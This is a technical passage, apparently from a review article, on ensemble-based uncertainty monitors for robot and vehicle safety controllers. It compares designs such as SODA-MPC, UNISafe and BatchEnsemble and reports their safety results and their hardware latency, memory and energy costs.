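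A small radio-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres a second during training when its controller used the ensemble's spread, and it drove at similar speeds. This result comes from only two training runs per setting. The final controller avoided collisions in almost 70% of its drives with or without the spread, so the ensemble did not clearly make the finished car safer.

### Steering around unfamiliar obstacles

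Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended this design to moving obstacles and tested the trained controller on altered inputs. In their simulation, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding one other moving agent. Five recurrent networks, also trained on resampled data, predict the probability of collision for each of 11 candidate movements. Each network runs 20 times with dropout, giving 100 predictions per movement. The planner picks the movement with the lowest cost:

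$$\lambda_v \mathrm{Var}(P) + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{mean}(P) + \lambda_g\, t_{\text{goal}},$$

where $P$ is the predicted collision probability and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. Unlike Kahn and colleagues, they do not multiply the uncertainty by speed. Slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway, so their agent turns towards directions in which the predictions agree.

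A penalty on uncertainty can prevent learning, because the agent avoids anything it has not tried. Lütjens and colleagues therefore started training with a negative $\lambda_v$, which rewarded uncertain movements, and gradually raised it. In one task, with an obstacle close to the starting point, a constant penalty produced a policy that collided in 80% of runs, while the rising penalty produced a better policy.

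For the main test, they altered the observations in four ways that the agent had never met in training. The comparison is with the same planner trained without the variance term:

| Test condition | Uncertainty | Collisions with the variance term |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | Similar |
| Noise added to positions and velocities | 0.820 | Fewer |
| Other agent's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
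| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | Similar |
| Other agent's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four altered conditions, but the size of the rise did not predict how much the variance term helped. Dropped observations produced the second-highest uncertainty, yet the variance term did not reduce collisions in that condition, although the agent with the term reached its goal sooner.

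In a further test, the researchers took the agent, which had trained with cooperative neighbours that also moved to avoid a collision, and gave it uncooperative ones. Uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the networks may be unable to distinguish the two, since even a cooperative neighbour walks in a straight line when it is far away. Another possible cause is dropout's known overconfidence. The failure matters because the paper itself used an uncooperative pedestrian as an example of a danger that the method should recognise.

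### Planning for the worst case after an alarm

The controllers of Kahn and Lütjens adjust their behaviour continuously as disagreement changes. SODA-MPC, which Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, designed for a car approaching a pedestrian, switches between two planners instead:

1. Ten small networks each receive the pedestrian's last 14 positions and predict the next one.
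2. The monitor measures how much the ten predictions differ.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the car plans a path around the pedestrian's predicted positions.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the car avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at a maximum speed of 4.5 metres a second, an area called the reachable set.
5. The car repeats the process every five time steps, or about every 0.2 seconds.

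Each prediction $p_m$ has two coordinates, so the spread is a covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)(p_m - \bar p)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The score is the largest singular value of $\Sigma$, which is the variance in the direction where the predictions differ most. Suppose the predictions vary independently along and across the road, with standard deviations of 20 and 5 centimetres. The variances are then 0.04 and 0.0025 square metres, so the score is 0.04. The alarm threshold in the experiments was 0.012, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres if the networks' outputs are in metres.

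Contreras and colleagues set this threshold by conformal calibration, choosing one random moment from each of 100 recorded pedestrian trajectories so that the scores would be independent. They took the 97th of the 100 sorted scores, for a nominal false-alarm rate of 4/101, or about 4%. The networks had trained on the rest of those trajectories, so the calibration moments may have been more similar to the training data than a new pedestrian's trajectory would be. The effect seems to have been small, because the false-alarm rate on ten held-out trajectories was 4.4%.

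In the closed-loop test, a simulated car drove at 10 metres a second towards a pedestrian who was crossing the road about 40 metres ahead. Each controller faced ten pedestrians who followed recorded paths and ten who followed them for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, which the researchers call "insurance fraud". A run with an ordinary pedestrian counted as a success if the car got past without a collision.

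| Controller | Success with ordinary pedestrians | When the pedestrian ran at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's average prediction only | 70% | Collided |
| SPDE, which adds a calibrated margin around the prediction | 60% | Collided |
| Worst-case planner only | Consistently failed to reach the goal | No collisions |
| SODA-MPC | 60% | No collisions |

SODA-MPC avoided every collision, but had one fewer success in ten than a controller that trusted the ensemble's prediction. The margin in SPDE did not help because it was calibrated on ordinary pedestrians, whose movements are a poor guide to how wrong a prediction will be when someone charges at the car.

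The worst-case planner fails when used alone because the reachable set grows so quickly. After two seconds its radius is 9 metres, on a road only 7.2 metres wide. SODA-MPC plans against this set only during an alarm. The ten ordinary runs produced 12 false alarms in 270 checks, but the car could return to its normal plan at the next check.

After the pedestrians changed course, the monitor raised an alarm at 210 of 230 checks, or 91.3%. The 20 misses were the first two checks in each of the ten runs, so the monitor detected every change, but about 0.4 seconds late. In that time, a car moving at 10 metres a second travels about 4 metres. The car had room to spare in this test, but it would have less if a pedestrian changed course closer to it.

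The fallback's safety also depends on the assumed maximum speed, which a cyclist could exceed. A sudden sprint is a favourable case for an ensemble because it appears directly in the positions the networks receive. Contreras and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shifts of this kind.

### Treating unpredictable outcomes as unsafe

A reachable set is easy to calculate for a pedestrian with a known top speed, but much harder for a robot arm that works from camera images, where a failure might be a spilled drink or a toppled tower. As a substitute, a world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how a command would change that state.

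An existing method, LatentSafe, uses a world model to train a value function $V(z)$, which estimates how close the robot will come to a failure from latent state $z$ if it does its best to avoid one. A safety filter then checks each command the robot's main policy proposes. If the value of the predicted next state is too low, a fallback policy chooses the command instead.

LatentSafe's weakness is that it trains on the world model's own predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car must avoid an area missing from the training data. When the car enters the area, the world model predicts that it has jumped to a safe place. A value function trained on that prediction would rate the dangerous command as safe.

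Their method, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance. The world model remains a single network. The score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which has the same form as mutual information but uses a different measure of entropy:

$$\mathrm{JRD} = H_2\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H_2(p_m), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log \int p(z)^2\,dz.$$

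This version of entropy has an exact formula for mixtures of Gaussians, so the filter does not have to estimate it by sampling. For two members that predict a single number, with means a distance $d$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the score reduces to

$$\mathrm{JRD} = \log \frac{2}{1 + e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}}.$$

If the means are 1 apart, the variance of the means is 0.25 for any $\sigma$. The divergence is 0.69 when $\sigma$ is 0.1, 0.12 when it is 1, and 0.01 when it is 3. The same gap between members therefore produces a much smaller divergence when both predict a noisy outcome.

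UNISafe sets its alarm threshold from whole trajectories. For block plucking, the main simulated task, Seo and colleagues found the score that 5% of the steps in each clean trajectory exceeded and calibrated the threshold on those scores. Calibrating on each trajectory's highest score protects better against false alarms, but the scores were noisy and the resulting threshold missed too many unfamiliar steps.

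During training, any predicted step where ensemble disagreement exceeds the threshold counts as a failure, just like a collision. The value function therefore falls before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, and the fallback policy learns to steer away early. With a detector that only raises an alarm, the robot must find a way out after it has entered the unfamiliar state.

In the block-plucking task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions:

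| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe, using the members' largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |
| UNISafe, using the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| UNISafe, using the divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

With the divergence as its score, UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe. Some of this gain may be because it intervened five times as often. But the choice of score also mattered, because with predicted variance UNISafe intervened about as often and failed more. With the variance of the means, the usual measure of disagreement, it had the fewest failures but left 28% of tasks unfinished.

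How much performance the filter sacrifices also depends on the policy it protects. With a policy trained by imitation on 200 safe demonstrations, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15% but raised unfinished tasks from 4% to 28%. Success rose only from 52% to 57%, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks. This is a good trade if a failure breaks something, but not if the robot could just try again.

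More training data can make the ensemble's warning unnecessary. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues trained filters on 1,000 safe trajectories plus a varying number of random ones, some of which hit an obstacle. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states. With no random trajectories, LatentSafe, which has no ensemble, scored 0.50 (chance), and UNISafe, which uses one, scored 0.84. With 50, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93. With 500 or more, both scored 0.97.

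On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. A person would have reacted to the filter's changes, but the recorded commands were fixed. Because every sequence had originally ended in collapse, the replays could not measure how often UNISafe spoils an attempt that would have succeeded.

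UNISafe can also halt the robot when even the fallback policy's command produces a score above the threshold. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block was a different colour, and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### Prediction errors instead of disagreement

A September 2026 paper challenges UNISafe's use of disagreement. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, argue that an ensemble can agree on predictions that are systematically wrong, and they compare predictions with what actually happens instead. At each step the robot encodes its latest camera image into a latent state $z_t$ and measures the distance to the state $\hat z_t$ that the world model had predicted:

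$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert.$$

The world model's recent prediction errors set the radius of a ball around the next predicted state. The filter searches this ball for the state with the lowest value and acts as if the model had predicted that state. When the model is accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes. After large errors the ball grows, up to a fixed limit.

The method adjusts the radius with adaptive conformal inference, which keeps a running target $\alpha_t$ for the share of errors that may fall outside the ball:

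$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error outside the radius lowers the target by 0.04, which enlarges the ball. An error inside raises it by 0.01.

The difference is clearest in a simulated car that trained on ordinary ground and then entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The zone causes a concept shift, which disagreement tends to miss. UNISafe's score barely changed and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the scores showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The prediction error rose sharply on entry, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

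Cao and Bansal then tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Without deliberate disruptions, their method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to that of the other filters. When they disrupted the world model by changing the time step between predictions or delaying the camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many tasks unfinished, and their method had the highest success rate.

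UNISafe's disagreement score was too high in this task. It repeatedly crossed the threshold, the fallback policy took over, and the arm ended up in more unfamiliar states, where the score remained high. The arm eventually stalled. Tests on recorded data would not show this cycle of alarms leading to more alarms, because the detector has no influence on a recorded trajectory.

In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed command sequences with each of four filters under three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed sequences. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new method still rescued many, because the violent command was unfamiliar. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new method made twice as many rescues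 as the next best filter. The late images still looked normal, and in the example Cao and Bansal show, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold.

Like PEDM, the new method can respond only after a bad prediction, which may be too late if the first unfamiliar command causes the accident. Disagreement could complement it, but Cao and Bansal did not test a filter that combined the two signals.

### Multiple valid outcomes and scores on the wrong scale

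Disagreement is also hard to interpret when a situation has several plausible outcomes, such as when a Jenga block might slide or stick. Each of UNISafe's networks predicts a single Gaussian, which would have to be wide to cover both outcomes. The divergence gives less weight to differences between wide predictions, so the filter could miss real disagreement. Seo and colleagues list the Gaussian assumption as a limitation of their method.

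Contreras and colleagues encountered a related problem with Trajectron++, a large network that predicts 25 possible paths for each pedestrian and learns to make them differ. Its uncertainty rose less clearly during abnormal behaviour than that of their small ensemble, so they flagged a trajectory if any step exceeded the threshold. This caught 91.7% of abnormal trajectories but also flagged 13.9% of ordinary ones, although they had set the threshold to flag only about 4% of individual steps. The test used a single Trajectron++ network, and the vehicle did not react to the alarms.

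Situations with several valid commands, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, are easier to handle. The design by Lütjens and colleagues treats left and right as separate candidate movements, so the ensemble members can agree that both are safe.

A score can also rank inputs correctly but have the wrong scale. This matters most for controllers like those of Kahn and Lütjens, which add the spread directly to a cost function. If a new set of networks disagrees half as much on every input, the robot becomes less cautious everywhere even though the ranking is unchanged, and engineers have to retune the weight on the spread.

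For controllers that use an alarm threshold, Seo and colleagues tested the effect of setting it wrongly in the driving simulation:

| Threshold | Safe states rated safe | Unsafe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 too low | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 too high | 98% | 43% |

Setting the threshold too high makes the filter overlook most unsafe states, whereas a threshold that is too low only makes it somewhat more cautious. SODA-MPC limits the damage from a badly scaled disagreement score differently, by using the score only to decide when the car switches planners. The size of the area the car then avoids depends on the pedestrian's maximum speed.

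### What a safety case could draw from these trials

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a controller with an ensemble monitor, the probability of harm in a hazardous situation is

$$P(\text{harm}) = (1-d)\,h + d f,$$

where $d$ is the probability that the alarm comes in time, $h$ is the probability of harm without a timely alarm, and $f$ is the probability of harm once the fallback has taken over in time. If $d$ is 0.9, $h$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.05, the monitor reduces the probability of harm from 0.8 to 0.125. Each quantity needs separate evidence.

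The evidence for $f$ can be strong. For example, SODA-MPC's worst-case planner relies on a physical limit that engineers can check without knowing anything about the networks. The planner still needs enough room to stop when the alarm is raised, so the fallback-safe controller of Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone always keeps a safe region within reach.

The evidence for $d$ is weak, because it comes from hazards the researchers chose. Conformal calibration does not help, since it limits only false alarms. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers one component, not the safety of the whole system. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances occur.

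The guarantee from Cao and Bansal concerns prediction errors, and its numbers are loose. With their hardware settings, it states with a probability of at least 75% that the share of steps whose error exceeds the radius is no more than

$$0.45 + \frac{17}{T}$$

in a run of $T$ steps. For 100 steps, this allows errors outside the radius 62% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. They state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

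The small number of trials is another limit. SODA-MPC had no collisions in ten runs with a charging pedestrian. If the true collision rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{10}$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 26%, so the ten runs rule out only collision rates above that, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 runs without a collision, and those runs would have to represent the hazards the car will meet.

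The evidence in these five studies comes from simulations, replayed commands and small laboratory trials, not from systems in regular service. Researchers deliberately made hazards a large share of the cases, and hazards would be much rarer on a public road. If 1 check in 10,000 involved a hazardous pedestrian, a monitor with SODA-MPC's measured rates would raise about 480 alarms for each real one.

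## Measured memory, latency and energy costs

Hardware often limits how many members an ensemble can have. Kahn and colleagues used 50 in simulation but had time for only five on their real robots. Memory, latency and energy use grow at different rates as an ensemble gets larger.

### How each cost grows with the number of members

The main costs are training, stored weights, working memory (space for the intermediate values that a network computes), latency (the time from input to result) and energy. The table gives each one as a multiple of the cost of a single network:

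| Cost | Members run one after another | Members run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Training | M | M |
| Stored weights | M | M |
| Working memory | About 1 | Up to M |
| Latency | M | Between 1 and M |
| Energy per prediction | About M | Often close to M |

Engineers train the ensemble members once, before deployment, and can train them at the same time on separate machines. Running the members uses the robot's memory and energy and adds latency.

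Running ensemble members one after another keeps working memory low because each member can overwrite the previous one's intermediate values, and the controller only has to keep the outputs. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) explains that the peak need during a forward pass determines a network's working memory, and that peak is the same for every member. Members that run in parallel each need their own working memory.

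The gain from parallel running depends on how busy one member keeps the processor. If one member uses a share $u$ of its capacity, M members in parallel take at least

$$\max(1, Mu)$$

times as long as one. Five members that each use 20% could ideally finish in the time of one. At 40% they would take twice as long, and at 100% five times as long, the same as in sequence.

In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) divided an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), into partitions and ran the large image network ConvNeXt-Large on partitions of different sizes. Its speed rose in proportion to the partition's size. Seven copies running at once, each on a seventh of the GPU, would therefore finish no sooner than if they ran one after another on the whole GPU. Smaller networks may leave part of a GPU idle, especially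 when they process one image at a time, as a controller's networks usually do.

Running ensemble members in parallel can save time without saving much energy. *HoliBench* (2026) reports that energy rose in proportion to latency on each of four devices, because average power stayed roughly constant. But in *CARB* (2026), energy rose by a factor of 35.4 and latency by a factor of only 11.2 across a range of batch sizes (the number of inputs that a GPU processes together), so average power must have roughly tripled as the GPU became busier. An engineer can therefore estimate the energy of a sequential ensemble from its latency, but the same method could greatly underestimate the energy of a parallel one.

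*Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices* (Lee, Choi and Park, 2026) compared ten image networks on one device and found that counts of arithmetic operations had limited value for predicting latency, partly because they omit other computations between layers. This limitation matters less when estimating the latency of M ensemble members from that of one, because the members share a design. An engineer can time one member on the target device and multiply by M.

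### Microcontrollers

Microcontrollers are small, cheap chips that hold the program and weights in flash memory and the intermediate values in a separate, smaller memory. Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, ran ensembles of two on a larger chip with 2 MB of flash (the STM32F767ZI) and a smaller one with 256 KB (the STM32L432KC):

| Chip | Task | One network | Two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Spoken commands | 22.7 ms | 45.4 ms |
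| Larger | CIFAR-10 images | 58.0 ms | 116.2 ms |
| Smaller | Spoken commands | 160.7 ms | 321.2 ms |
| Smaller | Handwritten digits | 5.0 ms | 9.3 ms |
| Smaller | CIFAR-10 images | 291.2 ms | Did not fit |

Two members took about twice as long as one because these chips cannot run them in parallel. At the larger chip's typical power of 285 milliwatts, the image network would use about 17 millijoules per prediction and the ensemble about 33.

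The program's size grew much less than the latency. On the larger chip, the second image network increased the program from 344.4 to 423.4 KB, since the two members share code and only the weights need another copy. At 79 KB per member, the chip's flash could hold about 20 more, but a prediction would then take over a second, so latency limits the ensemble's size long before storage does.

Only one ensemble did not fit on the smaller chip. It exceeded the chip's memory by just 1.9 KB, so an ensemble with slightly smaller members might have fitted, but it would still have taken nearly 0.6 seconds per prediction, too slow for most control tasks.

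*Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) warns that exceeding the available working memory can make predictions fail silently. A monitor that failed this way might raise no alarms.

*SNAP-UQ* (2025) reports a much smaller increase in latency for a speech ensemble on a microcontroller, from 60 to 70 milliseconds. Full-sized members run one after another could not be that fast. The same comparison lists a network as faster with an added monitor than without one. The doubling that Ghanathe and Wilton measured is therefore more credible.

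### An embedded GPU

Robots that process camera images often carry a more powerful computer. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, used an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer with a GPU, in its 30-watt mode. Their networks estimate the distance to every point in a camera image. They measured ensembles of ten for two designs, a large one based on ResNet50 and a compact one called FastDepth:

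| Cost per image | One ResNet50 network | Added by the ensemble | One FastDepth network | Added by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 27 ms | 252 ms | 12 ms | 112 ms |
| Energy | About 200 mJ | 1,857 mJ | About 70 mJ | 608 mJ |
| Memory | 138.3 MB | 1,245 MB | 15.8 MB | 142.6 MB |

(The single-network energies are estimates from the ensemble's share of the total.)

Sudhakar and colleagues attribute about 90% of the latency, energy and memory to uncertainty estimation. That share follows almost entirely from the choice of ten ensemble members, because one network is enough for a prediction and the other nine are needed only to estimate uncertainty. With the default of five members, the share would be about 80%.

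A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. A single ResNet50 network can do this, but the ensemble needs 279 milliseconds, so it could process fewer than four images a second. At that rate, the ensemble would draw about 7.4 watts, compared with about 0.7 watts for a single network at the same rate.

An ensemble's running time and memory use depend heavily on the size of its members. An ensemble of ten FastDepth networks takes 124 milliseconds in total, less than half the time of the ResNet50 ensemble, and uses about as much memory as a single ResNet50 network and its output. Two FastDepth members would take about 25 milliseconds, fast enough to process every camera frame, although a disagreement score from only two members is very noisy.

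### An object detector with a 50-millisecond deadline

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) measured the latency of an ensemble of five object detectors on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. One detector took 10.7 milliseconds. The ensemble took 53.4 milliseconds, with its members run one after another to save memory.

Latency rose fivefold, but the number of weights only doubled, from 43.17 million to 89.27 million. The members share one frozen encoder, and only the decoders and output layers are separate. If the shared part has $S$ million weights and each separate part has $D$ million, then

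$$S + D = 43.17, \qquad S + 5D = 89.27.$$

This gives about 11.5 million weights for each separate part and 31.6 million for the shared encoder. Five complete detectors would have 216 million.

Sharing the encoder also limits how well disagreement between the decoders can detect unfamiliar objects. If the encoder turns an unfamiliar object into the features of a familiar one, all five decoders receive those features and may agree on the wrong label.

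In a car running this detector with a control period of 50 milliseconds, the single detector would finish 39.3 milliseconds before the deadline and the ensemble 3.4 milliseconds after it. At 20 metres a second, the car would travel 0.85 metres in the extra 42.7 milliseconds the ensemble takes.

The actual delay could be longer than 53.4 milliseconds. If the controller issues commands only every 50 milliseconds, it cannot use the result until the next command, at 100 milliseconds. By then the car has travelled 2 metres since the camera took the image, compared with 1 metre for the single detector.

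These times are also optimistic because they cover only the decoder. The encoder, camera and planner add to the total, and an embedded GPU would probably be slower than a workstation GPU. Reducing the ensemble to four members would bring the decoding time to about 43 milliseconds and leave only 7 milliseconds for everything else.

### Why worst-case time matters

A real-time system has to produce every result by its deadline, so an average latency below the deadline is not enough. Suppose five members usually take 9 milliseconds each, or 45 in total. If one takes 15, the total rises to 51 and the controller misses a 50-millisecond deadline.

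When the members run in parallel, the controller must wait for the slowest one. If each member finishes on time in 99% of control periods, and delays are independent, all five finish on time in only 95%. Delays are unlikely to be independent in practice, since members that share a GPU compete for its memory and computing units.

The latencies from Sudhakar and colleagues are averages over 100 video sequences, so they do not show how late the slowest predictions were. Martín and colleagues looked for the highest rate at which a network never missed its deadline:

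1. Run the network 1,000 times and set a starting rate from the average of the five slowest times.
2. Raise the rate until a prediction misses its deadline.
3. Test the highest successful rate on three more batches of 1,000 predictions.
4. If any prediction is late, lower the rate and test again.

Even this test does not establish the worst-case delay. If delays are independent, 3,000 predictions without a missed deadline rule out only miss rates above about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At 20 predictions a second, that rate would mean one late result every 50 seconds on average.

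In tests where a second process competed for the GPU, partitions that separate both computing units and memory, available on the A100, isolated the processes well. The Jetson Orin Nano, a smaller relative of the AGX Orin, supports only a weaker kind of partition that reserves computing units but leaves memory shared. It also supports only two partitions, so the members of a five-model ensemble could not each have their own.

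Designers must also decide what the controller does when a disagreement score arrives late. It could treat the missing score as an alarm, but every delay on a familiar input would then trigger the fallback controller. If it continued without the score, it would have no monitor during that period. Scoring with only the members that finished would avoid both problems, but the score would be noisier and need its own threshold.

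### When an ensemble costs little

Many control networks are far smaller than an object detector. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, reports times for a network with two layers of 50 units on an ARM Cortex-A76, a general-purpose processor found in small robots. A single network took 0.46 milliseconds to process 1,000 inputs, and an ensemble of ten took 4.58 milliseconds.

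A planner could use such an ensemble as a dynamics model and compare 1,000 candidate commands at once. The 4.58 milliseconds would take 9% of a 50-millisecond control period, or 23% of a 20-millisecond one. Planning several steps ahead would multiply the time, because each prediction depends on the state before it. Ten steps would take about 46 milliseconds, nearly all of the 50-millisecond period.

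Klein's ensemble times are almost exactly ten times the single-network times in every test, so they may have been calculated rather than measured separately. That would make little difference here, since ten networks of the same design run in sequence should take about ten times as long as one.

Running the monitor more slowly than the controller also reduces computation. With the object detector, the car could run one member on every image for control and the other four only on every fourth image, spread over four control periods with one in each. Each period would then need two decoder runs instead of five, which would reduce decoding time from 53.4 to 21.4 milliseconds and should reduce energy use by a similar proportion.

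In exchange, each disagreement score would take up to 200 milliseconds to complete, and a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 4 metres in that time. New scores would also arrive only every 200 milliseconds. That may be acceptable for gradual changes such as fading light, but not for a pedestrian who suddenly runs towards the car at close range.

### Quantization, compilers and accelerators

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for weights to a quarter, so five 8-bit members need only 1.25 times as much as one 32-bit network. The ensemble still needs five times as much weight memory as a single 8-bit network.

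Compilers that adapt a network to a particular processor have a similar effect. In Klein's tests on the Cortex-A76, tuning cut the time for one small image classifier to process 128 images from 26.5 to 2.55 milliseconds, and the time for an ensemble of ten from 265 to 25.5 milliseconds. The ensemble still took ten times as long as the single network, but tuning made it fast enough for a controller with a 50-millisecond period. Comparing an optimised single network with an unoptimised ensemble would therefore exaggerate the ensemble's added latency.

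A faster accelerator shortens each forward pass. It can also reduce the ratio of ensemble latency to single-model latency if one member leaves much of the accelerator idle. The benefit is smaller when the members have to share memory. On the Jetson Orin devices, the GPU and the main processor use the same memory, so members running in parallel may compete for it with each other and with the rest of the control software.

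Quantization can also change the disagreement score. If a steering command from −1 to 1 is stored in 8 bits, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, which is as large as the standard deviation of the three networks' commands on the familiar road. Rounding could noticeably enlarge or shrink such a small spread, though it would barely affect the spread of 0.29 on the unfamiliar road. Keeping the outputs at higher precision would avoid that rounding, but 8-bit weights could still change the networks' predictions. Engineers should therefore set the alarm threshold using the quantized networks that will run on the robot.

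## Comparisons with ensembles that share weights

Quantization reduces the resources each member needs, but the ensemble still needs M times the resources of one quantized network. Sharing weights between members can reduce that ratio. It saves storage, but it saves computation only if the members also share intermediate results, which they do not do in several designs.

The table compares eight designs with a plain ensemble of the same number of members by the arithmetic each needs. It omits working memory because a plain ensemble that runs its members in sequence already needs only about as much as one network.

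| Design | What members share | What differs | Costs reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | One weight matrix per layer | Two scaling vectors per layer | Storage, and latency if the hardware has spare capacity |
| Monte Carlo dropout | All weights | Which units are switched off | Training, storage |
| Multi-input multi-output network (MIMO) | The hidden layers | Input and output connections | Training, storage, latency, energy |
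| Packed-Ensembles | Nothing, but each member is narrower | All weights | Training, storage, latency, energy |
| Tiny Deep Ensemble | All weights outside the normalization layers | Normalization layers | Training, storage, and latency if the hardware has spare capacity |
| Last-layer ensemble | The early layers | The last layers | Training, latency, energy, and storage if the last layers are small |
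| QUTE | Nearly the whole network | Small output blocks | Storage, latency, energy |
| GroupEnsemble | The whole object detector | Learned search vectors | Training, storage, latency, energy |

### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba introduced BatchEnsemble in 2020. Each layer has one weight matrix $W$ that all members share. Member $i$ also has a vector $r_i$, with one number per output, and a vector $s_i$, with one number per input. Its weights are

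$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\mathsf T}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The matrix $r_i s_i^{\mathsf T}$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Each member of the weight-sharing ensemble adds 1,024 parameters, so four members add 4,096, or 1.6%. A plain ensemble of four needs three more copies of the layer, which adds 300%.

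The computation does not shrink in the same way. For an input $x$, member $i$ computes

$$W_i x = r_i \circ \big(W (s_i \circ x)\big).$$

The shared matrix multiplies a different vector for each member, so four members need four matrix multiplications. A GPU can process them as one batch, which saves time if a single member would leave the GPU partly idle. A microcontroller has to do them in sequence. On the larger chip that Ghanathe and Wilton tested, latency limited a plain ensemble long before storage did, so BatchEnsemble would save storage that the chip already had to spare.

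Engineers train all the members together. Each member has its own loss, and the gradients from all of them update the shared matrix.

The rank-one rule limits how members can differ. A member can double every weight that leaves one input, or every weight that reaches one output, but it cannot double a single weight alone. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, prove that the weight combinations available to BatchEnsemble have measure zero among those available to a deep ensemble, so a random set of separate networks would almost never satisfy the rule. This does not prove that the members must behave alike, because even a restricted set of weights can produce very different functions.

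### Two studies that disagree about BatchEnsemble

In *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024), BatchEnsemble matched a deep ensemble. The networks learned to recognise five industrial parts from synthetic images, and the OOD images showed ten other parts. With eight members, BatchEnsemble was 98.65% accurate on the five parts, compared with 98.53% for the deep ensemble and 97.72% for a single network. Its mutual information rose on the other ten much as the deep ensemble's did.

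Thuy and Benoit then mixed 1,500 familiar images with 3,000 images of new parts. A classifier that accepted every image could be right on at most a third of them. When the models accepted only their least uncertain predictions, a single network was right on about 45% of those and the deep ensemble on about 65%. BatchEnsemble did better than the deep ensemble at every uncertainty limit.

Zamyatin and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result with four members, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers:

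| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Mutual information, CIFAR-10 | Mutual information, house numbers | Parameters (millions) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.893 | – | – | 11.17 | 15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.884 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 11.17 | 18 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.888 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 11.22 | 61 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.924 | 0.037 | 0.277 | 44.71 | 75 |

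BatchEnsemble's accuracy and AUROC were close to those of the single network, and its members hardly disagreed. The AUROC measures how well the highest class probability detects house numbers, so it does not test disagreement directly. BatchEnsemble's average mutual information was five times as high on house numbers as on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.5 times for the deep ensemble. Small mutual information values can still rank inputs correctly, so these averages do not rule out a usable signal, but rounding errors in an 8-bit network could easily obscure it.

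In a second test, Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits. BatchEnsemble's members almost always chose the same label, even for corrupted digits and images of clothing, and their weights were nearly identical.

The two studies differed in several ways:

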